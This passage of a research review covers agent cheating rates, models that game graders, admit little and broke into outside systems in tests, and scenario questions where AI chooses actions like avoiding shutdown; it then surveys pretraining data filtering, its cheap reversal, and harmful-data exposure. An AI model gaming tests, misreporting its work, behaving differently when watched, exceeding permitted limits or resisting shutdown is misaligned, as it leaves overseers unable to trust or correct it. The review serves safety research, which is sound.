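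The gains also held up reasonably well when the researchers tried to undo them. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona affected it less than they affected the comparison model, while prompts that asked for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The model with beneficial-trait training held up far better on evaluations outside medicine than a model that had received no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the beneficial-trait training, because ordinary RL might have provided some of the protection.

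These results support the claim that what a model learns in one area can change its behaviour in others. They are also evidence against the more pessimistic claim that only misbehaviour spreads. A developer whose training includes some exploitable tasks might be able to offset their influence with a modest amount of good material, but nobody has established how much would offset the kind of training that produced Hacker-Opus.

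A reward-seeking model would also improve on evaluations of honesty if training taught it that graders reward honesty. The improvement across unfamiliar subjects and grading methods makes this explanation less likely, because the model would have to recognise what many different graders reward. It remains possible, since a test of honesty is often easy to recognise. Measuring the grader gap in the two models would test this more directly.

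### How often released models cheat

The leading commercial models do not all cheat often, so large-scale RL does not always produce a strong habit of cheating. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates below come from Faisal and from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

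| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. Small differences mean little because there were only 25 scenarios, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal notes that the company pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Neither the small number of scenarios nor the possible conflict of interest comes close to explaining the difference between 0.8 and 62.8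 percent.

That difference suggests that a high rate of cheating is avoidable and depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. According to The Decoder, AISI similarly found in its own cyber tests that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, and that raw capability is only part of the explanation.

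However, the absolute rates depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is unremarkable there, but when METR tested it with different tasks and software, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated that way. A model that scores 0.8 percent on Gray Swan's scenarios may cheat much more often on tasks it cannot complete.

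### Why less visible cheating is hard to interpret

A falling rate of cheating may mean that a model has become more honest, or that it has become better at recognising when a grader will object. For example, one model might cheat in 2 percent of runs under all conditions, while a second cheats in 40 percent of runs when it thinks no one is checking its methods, and never otherwise. If the second model recognises the check in 95 percent of test runs, it will also cheat in 2 percent of them (0.05 × 40). If both models are then deployed to customers, and the second believes that someone is checking in only 10 percent of tasks, it will cheat in 36 percent of all tasks (0.9 × 40), while the first will still cheat in 2 percent.

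Training can make a model more or less likely to cheat. Developers can discourage cheating by penalising it, but the penalty applies only to cheating that the grader detects. Penalising suspicious reasoning has the same drawback, because the model may learn not to write that reasoning down.

OpenAI faced this ambiguity when it compared o3 at the end of capability training with the version released after alignment training. On the test involving falsified reports, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent of samples, and visible metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI says the model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or may have stopped writing its calculations down, and that it cannot yet tell which. On an impossible coding task, visible metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. On a test where doing well would block the model's own deployment,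 metagaming and misaligned actions both increased.

Current models are not always good at guessing what a test measures, which limits how well they can hide. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests of deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured in roughly 70 percent of the samples in which it tried to game the test. A model that makes this mistake so often should give itself away fairly often. This is some reason to believe today's low cheating rates, but it will weaken if models get better at working out what they are being tested on.

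Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Even when they described what they had done, they often said the rules allowed it, though they may sometimes have sincerely misunderstood the rules.

After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that "biased reasoning", one of the problems it examined, had become less common across successive production models. It suggests that better RL and alignment environments were responsible. But it also acknowledges that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the break-ins. It has since added tests aimed directly at this behaviour, including a broken hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within its permitted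 limits.

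## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data keep the ability out?

If RL cannot supply basic skills that a model lacks, data filtering might prevent some dangerous abilities by removing the text they depend on. In experiments so far, filtering has kept a good deal of specialised knowledge out of small models with little harm to their other abilities. But the protection is limited. In two cases where researchers worked out the cost, someone who already had the missing data could retrain the model for less than $100. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it finds in its prompt.

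### How a filter works

The developer first defines the unwanted subject, usually by collecting examples. For a model that should know ordinary biology but not how to make a pathogen more dangerous, experts gather papers on the unwanted subject and papers on the rest of biology. Software then screens the training data, often in two stages. The first is a keyword search, which takes little enough computation to run on every document. In the second, a classifier, a small model trained on the experts' examples, estimates how likely each document containing the keywords is to belong to the unwanted subject. The developer removes the documents that score above some threshold, may replace them with others, and trains the model from scratch.

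Wherever a filter's threshold is set, catching more dangerous documents means removing more harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are dangerous. An aggressive filter might catch 98 of them but also remove 125 harmless documents. A more cautious filter might remove only 20 harmless documents but miss 20 dangerous ones. The aggressive filter's recall, the share of dangerous documents it catches, is 98 percent. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are dangerous, is 44 percent (98 of 223).

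*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports both percentages for a keyword list tested on a sample rich in biology papers. Dangerous documents are much rarer on the web than in that sample. The study's main training set had about 410 million documents, and the keyword list flagged 8.42 percent of them, or about 34.5 million. If one document in a thousand was dangerous, nearly 99 percent of the flagged documents were harmless, and a recall of 98 percent would still have left about 8,200 dangerous ones in the data. How much a model could learn from those is uncertain, and it may increase as models learn more from fewer examples.

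### The *Deep Ignorance* models

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The filtering targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", their term for facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but closely related to what someone would need to build a biological weapon.

To make the keyword list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, and kept 6,178 of the terms. A document with at least two of these terms counted as suspicious. They set the classifier to remove too much rather than too little. The classifier rejected a document if, by its estimate, any part had more than about a 1 percent chance of belonging to the subject.

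They concentrated on two filters. The stronger one removed every suspicious document without using the classifier. The weaker one did the same for the main training set, but used the classifier to keep harmless documents in a smaller, higher-quality set that the models trained on last. This cut the share removed from that set from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Even when they ran the classifier on both sets, filtering added only 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training. Experimentation is the larger expense, because testing a new filter requires pretraining a new model. The computing contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000.

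The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat questions, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the biothreat questions. The first row probably overstates what the filtered models know, because models can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. On the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but some clues may remain. For the second row, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without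 showing it the alternatives. On that test, filtering lowered scores to about the level of guessing.

General ability barely changed. But the unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable either, so the results are weak evidence of how much ability filtering would remove from a model that could really help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on papers about the unwanted subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the suppression but did not affect the filtered models. Many people retrain open-weight models for ordinary purposes, and they could undo this kind of suppression without meaning to.

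The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation would not stop an attacker, but argue that the need for good data might. Another team had spent more than $200,000 putting together the papers and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, but an attacker wouldn't need the questions, and the papers came from a public database. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting the data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expertise.

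Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy for a non-expert to answer with the abstract but hard without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with suppression applied after training resisted answering even then, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

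The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by rewriting the dangerous papers with false information and training models on them, hoping to confuse the models. This failed and often raised scores on the biothreat questions, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering out whole documents is too coarse. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Dangerous knowledge may be scattered in the same way, and a document filter could then remove it only by also removing the harmless text around it.

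The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their classifier judged each token by the words on both sides, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then tried two methods. In one, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model never saw them.

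For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. Filtering also had more effect on larger models, across a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measure this effect by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, that was about a thirtieth of the computation with document filtering, and less than a 7,000th when placeholders replaced the filtered tokens. One token-filtered model began an answer with the false claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and the largest model trained with placeholders scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

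Late in training, a model needs much more computation for a slight improvement in prediction, so a moderate gap in prediction can produce a ratio of 7,000 without the knowledge being 7,000 times harder to restore. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical papers, the placeholder version needed 13 times as much text to recover as a model whose knowledge they had suppressed after training. The document-filtered version needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered by document and found an advantage of more than tenfold, so how long the effect of filtering lasts seems to depend heavily on the subject, the models and the suppression method used for comparison.

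A filtered model can still learn to refuse. After the same refusal training, the placeholder model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without starting to refuse ordinary requests. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the placeholder model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, it could not easily learn to answer some medical questions and refuse others, because all of medicine is unfamiliar to it.

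They concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful uses. With such knowledge, the developer mainly wants to control what the model does for a particular user, but filtering removes the knowledge for everyone. They suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. A developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material, although this would cost more than using a single model.

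Their classifier also looks for text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine, so it may miss influential passages that don't mention the subject. Randomly changing a small share of the labels made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for such errors, but it removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

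### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small share of the parameters for this purpose. In one experiment they set aside about 3 percent of the components in each layer. Training then works as follows:

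1. Text that a classifier confidently labels as dangerous changes only the reserved parameters.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. Text with no confident label changes the whole network as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Labelling errors do less damage with this method than with filtering. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, dangerous text that the classifier missed mostly changes that part too, so what the model learned from it is mostly removed along with that part. Shilov and colleagues tested the method by removing biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. It balanced removing biology against keeping general knowledge better than two data filters did, but the model needed about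 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after suppression.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces versions that would otherwise each require a separate model trained on filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

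The advantage of modules was clearest when labels were missing. With only half of the data labelled, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model 85 percent of the way through training. With modules, the figure was 60 percent, which is a real improvement but still leaves the model with considerable ability in those subjects.

Their cybersecurity result shows that a developer can remove knowledge of the field's literature, but not that a developer can remove the skill of finding a flaw in a program. The module learned from cybersecurity research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted more such papers. The rest of the model still trained on a large collection of ordinary code. The skill of finding flaws may come largely from general coding ability, which no developer would want to put in a removable module.

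The modular approach suits open-weight models if the developer deletes the modules before release. A company that keeps the modules for trusted customers still has a complete model, so a thief who stole all the parameters would also get the dangerous abilities.

*Mark, Don't Erase (2026)* proposes putting a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training data instead of removing them, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns to recognise what it should refuse. Because the dangerous ability would remain, the marker could complement refusal training but would not replace filtering.

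### A test on proteins

The most direct later test of filtering used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without.

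Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models performed best. The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact trend with size is uncertain.

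Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored average performance at every model size. It cost the most for the model with 3 billion parameters, between $47 and $79. That excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. The cost rose with size, which gives some hope that retraining much larger models would be expensive enough to deter people. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models also needed more data to recover, as a share of their pretraining data, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that they needed less. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how expensive it would be to retrain a filtered model as large as those leading developers now use.

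### What developers and official reports say

Maiwald and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models. They name two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out genetic or protein data from many viruses. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. But outsiders can rarely judge how well it works. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that the companies that mentioned filtering did not explain precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

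Developers may do only limited filtering. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company filtered the open-weight model's pretraining data for duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material, but left filtering for individual harms to the future. Beam has 501 billion parameters and went through more than 100 million rollouts of RL, during which its abilities kept improving with no sign of levelling off. An unusually large amount of RL could therefore build on whatever dangerous knowledge remained after pretraining.

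The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, an assessment by a large group of experts, calls filtering training data effective against some undesired abilities and promising for open-weight models. It adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and that how abilities emerge from training data is not fully understood. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* draws a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies, and notes that filtering has also given less durable protection for niche scientific topics. It leaves open whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive cybersecurity.

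### Could exploration bring the ability back?

None of the studies cited here trained a filtered model by RL to solve problems and then measured whether the missing ability returned. O'Brien and colleagues did not even train their models to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training, including RL from human feedback, would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.

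Research on combining skills gives some reason for optimism. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, with ten plausible choices at each. A model that knows nothing about the procedure would get every step right about once in ten billion attempts, so RL would have nothing to reinforce.

But a filter usually leaves some relevant knowledge in the model. If the model knew enough to get each step right half the time, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, which is more than often enough for RL to learn from. Like the model in Qu's digit-string experiment, a filtered model that fails every question on a safety test may still be able to learn the ability through RL.

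RL can also teach a model facts if the answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer will guess correctly about a quarter of the time, and rewarding those guesses reinforces the correct answer. A developer that filtered a subject out of its pretraining data but then used graded questions on it in RL would put some of the knowledge back, so the filter has to cover training environments as well as documents.

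An attacker using RL would also need a way to grade the model's attempts, which is much harder to build for laboratory procedures than for attacks on software. RL is therefore most likely to rebuild a missing ability in cybersecurity, where filtering is also hardest because the ability overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

Search tools are a simpler way around a filter. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can answer questions from an abstract it has just been given. They point out that a person with the same search tool could read the text without the model's help. That is a good reply when the answer is a single fact in one abstract, but a weaker one when an agent can find fifty papers and combine them, which they did not test. A model that uses search during RL might also retain some of what it finds. When it copies a retrieved fact into its reasoning and the rollout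 earns a reward, the update makes those words more likely. Whether this would produce lasting knowledge is untested.

A model might also work out the missing knowledge from science that the filter allowed. The nearest evidence comes from the protein models, where Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model, or 33 percent on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered one remained behind. The fine-tuning may have made both models better at the task without teaching the filtered one much about viruses.

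However, they also found that when they removed only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, so knowledge of the remaining viruses did little to make up for the missing data. But these models predict sequences and, unlike a large language model trained by RL, cannot reason through a problem in writing, look something up or try again.

O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers could test this. They could train both models with the same RL on permitted biology problems, once with a search tool and once without, then compare pass@k on the biothreat questions with the tool removed. If the filtered model caught up only after training with search, it would have learned the material from what it retrieved. If it caught up without search, it would have rebuilt the knowledge from permitted science or from traces that the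 filter missed. In that case, removing documents would offer much less protection than the present results suggest.

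## Can a model be safer for having learned from harmful material?

A model that has never read about a harm may be worse at recognising it, refusing to take part in it or helping someone defend against it. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep or rewrite some of the harmful material in training data instead of deleting it. Experiments with small models support this approach when the harm is a tendency, such as abusive language or a readiness to go along with bad requests. The case for it is much weaker when the harm depends on precise knowledge. What models learn from text has also carried over poorly to exploits they discover in RL.

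### The case for exposure

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that later training teaches a model to bypass the mechanism that produces toxic text but does not remove it, and that further training can reactivate it, even by accident. They argue that if the knowledge is going to stay, the model should have enough of it to notice when its own output is toxic. People often give offence because they don't know all the ways a remark can be offensive, and a model may have the same problem. They also cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

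In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write that "safety is not about censorship." They compare a model to a child, who learns about violence and discrimination at home or in a classroom, with an adult to explain them.

Recognising a harm, refusing to assist with it and defending against it require different amounts of knowledge. A model can recognise a request for a weapon without knowing how to build one. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model even learned to decline medical questions more reliably than a model that knew medicine. Defence requires more knowledge, because a model that helps a laboratory identify an unusual pathogen needs to know a lot about pathogens. The argument for training on harmful material is therefore strongest for defence, but the experiments have mostly tested recognition and refusal.

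### Adding toxic text

Li and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent across models, in steps of five percentage points. Every model got the same amount of clean text, so none did worse simply from having less of it. The researchers trained each version twice.

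They expected toxic text to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its greatest overlap with any other concept:

E = max |v · w|

Here v is the concept's direction and w is another concept's direction, both of length one. An entanglement of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the concept shares its direction with another. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. Its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of that feature.

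This matters for steering, a method that suppresses a concept by pushing the model's activity away from that concept's direction while it writes. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for a harmless concept, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the model 9 units away from the harmless concept. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units.

Simple classifiers applied to the language models' internal activity detected toxicity better when the models' training data included 4chan text. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but more of the models' components became very good detectors, which matters because steering uses only the best 30.

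The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent toxic text. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column shows how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a lower figure means it has kept more of its general ability.

| Training data and treatment | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
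|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. But with weak steering, it scored lower on Toxigen than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxic output on Toxigen, but reduced its general ability more than the clean model's. The benefit of steering shrank when toxic text made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

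The effect also appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The model with 10 percent toxic text scored 27.5 on Toxigen, compared with 38.9 for the clean one. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples reduced the difference to less than two points. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The attacks succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 prompts for the model with toxic text and 46 percent for the clean model, a difference of only 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

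These results favour exposure only if the steering stays on. Whoever runs a model controls the steering, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch it off and be left with the more toxic of the two models. A company that runs its model on its own computers has less reason to worry about this.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues kept the subject matter of harmful web pages but changed how the pages presented it. They scored documents for harm from 0 to 5 and used a language model to rewrite milder material with explanation and context. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons, and the researchers turned these dialogues into articles of moral education.

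The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and gave all of them the same safety training. Right afterwards, the models rarely complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. After that, the model trained on raw web text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and a model trained only on documents that scored 0 complied with 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten pages lowered that second figure to 33.6 percent, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding the moral education lowered it to 20.0 percent. The models' average scores on nine tests of general ability stayed between 42.7 and 43.5 percent.

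Another method reduced compliance to about 8 percent. During pretraining, the researchers scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, the software compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning left compliance at about 30 percent.

The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is the most direct evidence that deleting harmful text can make a model less safe. But the difference is only five points, and Maini and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much such figures vary. The larger improvements came from adding refusals and moral lessons, which show the model how to behave well and so might have helped even a model that had seen no raw harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues later tested several of these models with other attacks. The filtered versions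 did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour could still make them misbehave.

The timing of such measures may matter too. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data sources fixed and introduced the measures after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Starting with a period of safe text alone often produced the most robust models under ordinary use. Introducing the measures from the start worked better with methods that steer the model as it writes, and gave a clearer internal separation between safe and harmful examples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further by adding first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10 percent of pretraining documents.

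### Stories about AI

Pretraining text also includes a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. If a model learns from this text how an AI is expected to behave, stories about bad AI could help make it behave badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, a filter removed about 9 percent of all pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1 percent of invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. These systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

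The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. The bad action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any later training.

| Training data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
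|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding stories of AI behaving well helped much more. Tice and colleagues point out that many of these stories show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data rarely described such a choice. Adding stories of AI behaving badly had a small effect that did not extend to other situations.

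All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time on the first group of questions, compared with 34 percent for the model with ordinary data. The model with extra bad stories also did better than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest, as Li and colleagues do, that an unwanted behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

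Training on the good stories lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Using the stories only in the last 1 percent of pretraining gave most of the benefit. After later training, a model trained this way chose badly 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for one trained on the stories from the start.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and Tice and colleagues did not train their models with RL. Results from developers are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as finding that the benefits tended to disappear when models learned to reason, and that behaviour did not clearly improve in more realistic tests. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues,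 2026) found that documents about Anthropic's written principles for its models improved behaviour in unfamiliar agent tasks, and that the improvement could survive RL.

### Knowledge and tendencies

The evidence that exposure to harmful material can make a model safer seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' success in filtering out biology. They offer a speculative hypothesis that would reconcile the two. Precise scientific or engineering knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so a developer can withhold it by removing them. A tendency, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without those documents. To resist such a tendency, a model may need to understand the bad behaviour.

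One reason to believe both results is that the two kinds of study measured different things. Maini and colleagues measured how often a model complied with requests, while O'Brien and colleagues measured a model's knowledge. A filtered model might agree to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but get every step wrong. It would look unsafe on the first test and safe on the second.

However, the distinction is less sharp than the hypothesis suggests, because withholding text can also weaken a tendency. Removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 points in Tice and colleagues' models, and Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than the others before steering. But filtering cannot make a model incapable of such behavior, since insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge.

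The hypothesis also implies that rewriting is the wrong way to handle dangerous knowledge. Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve the facts, which makes sense for a page about a lynching but would leave the dangerous details in a laboratory procedure for making a weapon. A developer could combine the methods by deleting the procedure and keeping a news story about an attack, with context. The model would then learn that such weapons exist and why they are terrible, but not how to make one.

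Official summaries have become more optimistic about using training data to improve safety. In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that harmful pretraining data sometimes improved safety and sometimes reduced it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that engineering this data can build strong safeguards against both harmful abilities and harmful tendencies. The small models in these studies offer some support for the claim about abilities and the claim about tendencies, but nobody has publicly tested either on a model close to the most capable ones.

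### Skill at finding software flaws

Skill at finding software flaws fits neither category, because it is not a fact that a model could look up, and a model can have it without any inclination to use it against someone. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, so their results do not settle how filtering would affect this skill.

Part of the skill does depend on specialised documents. Descriptions of past attacks and of ways around particular defences make up a small share of the web, and a filter could remove many of them. A model trained without them would probably know fewer standard methods and take longer to turn a flaw into a working attack.

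But the core of the skill overlaps with ordinary debugging. If a website checks a user's password on every page except one, a programmer repairing the site and an intruder looking for a way in both have to notice the missing check. A model can learn to notice such errors from ordinary code and bug reports. The hypothesis is that filtering works when knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which is not true of this skill.

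The case for exposure is stronger for hacking than for biology, because the skill is likely to develop anyway and defenders need it. But the evidence that exposure makes a model easier to control mostly concerns toxicity, which is usually visible in the text itself. A request to find the flaw in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. The request is harmful when the requester lacks permission, so a clearer internal representation of hacking would not by itself enable a model to refuse the right requests. Training text could teach the model to ask about permission, but the model would still have to judge whether the answer was true.

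### Do lessons from text carry over to RL?

When a model discovers an exploit in RL, it may not have learned it from any document, so a filter may have had no document to remove. Text might still help by teaching the model in advance what cheating is and why to avoid it.

The documents a model is trained on can influence what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical fine-tuning but adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended values they had been trained on beforehand. Baines and colleagues found the same effect, then tested how easily fine-tuning could override it. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading crews, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same choice.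 When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured price over the charter reduced this to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

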